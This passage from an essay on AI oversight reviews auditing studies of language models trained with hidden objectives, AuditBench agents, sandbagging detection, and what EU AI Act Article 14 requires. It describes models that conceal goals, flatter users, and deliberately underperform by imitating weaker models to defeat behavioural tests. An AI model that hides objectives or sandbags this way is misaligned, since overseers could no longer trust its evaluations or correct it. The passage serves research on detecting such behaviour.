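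In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques for uncovering a model's secret, which they already knew. One of the simplest relied on a language model's ability to write either side of a conversation. They had trained the model to keep its secret when it answered as the assistant, but it often revealed the secret when they had it write the user's messages, so this technique didn't require inspecting the model's activations.

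Later exercises replaced the human teams with AI agents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had an agent investigate the same model. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. Their agent sometimes benefited from tools that inspect a model's insides, but it did best with tools that only question the model. Some tools that worked well when tested separately did not help the agent, since accurate clues are of little use to an investigator that cannot tell which ones matter.

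All these investigators knew there was something to find. A real overseer does not know this, and must decide how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a single agent with a 13 per cent success rate searches and finds nothing, that chance falls only to 8.8 per cent. It would fall to about 6 per cent with a success rate of 42 per cent, and to 2.7 per cent with the human teams' rate of three in four. Even these figures assume that the investigators never raise a false alarm and that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

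In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues studied whether overseers can detect *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some sandbagging and some innocent, and another team could not reliably tell which were which. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests of behaviour. Methods that looked inside the models were more promising but sometimes gave misleading signals. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct solution brought out its full ability, but this sometimes improved innocent models too. These results matter for Anthropic's rating because an overseer who relies on the models' capabilities being limited has to be sure that the models are not hiding any.

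Anthropic's decision meets few of the tests in section 2. Nobody verified that the models were aligned, has a short account of their aims, or could rebuild them from one. Evaluators can roughly predict which tasks a model will manage, but they did not foresee the break-ins. Interventions have answered a few what-if questions, such as the one about Sonnet's suspicions. The teaching test does not apply, since the decision did not involve learning a skill from the models. The decision does best on the test of knowing where the explanation stops holding. METR's reason for accepting the rating depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it will clearly fail once they become capable enough.

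### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes understanding a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can reach the understanding quoted in section 1, notice anomalies, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

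Suppose a recruiter oversees a system that ranks applications. To satisfy Article 14, the recruiter would have to know which jobs the system was tested on, and that it is unreliable for, say, people who have changed careers. The recruiter should also be able to notice when it suddenly rejects nearly everyone from one college. The provider could learn all of this from tests. Article 14 does not require anyone to know which features inside the network lower an applicant's score. It also requires providers to enable the recruiter's understanding only "as appropriate and proportionate".

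The Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of mechanisms in its rules on technical documentation. Providers must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and what they designed the system to optimise. The developers of ACAS X could have supplied an excellent description like this. For a trained network, the description would cover the training method and the goal, but those do not determine what the network learned.

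The law's lack of a requirement about mechanisms is partly defensible. In the apartment-price experiments described in section 2, people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its worst errors. A recruiter with a diagram of the network might likewise do worse than one with a short list of known failures. But the list can include only failures that testing found, and a recruiter cannot tell whether the provider missed any. Checking for missed failures requires specialists with access to the system.

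Article 14 did not apply to Anthropic's decision. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, test them against attacks, and assess and reduce serious risks. These rules do not require developers to explain how the model works either. Article 14 becomes relevant when somebody builds a model like Claude into a high-risk system. The overseer is then someone like the recruiter, who knows far less about the model than Anthropic does.

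The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer that starts using a ranking system before December 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without Article 14 ever applying.
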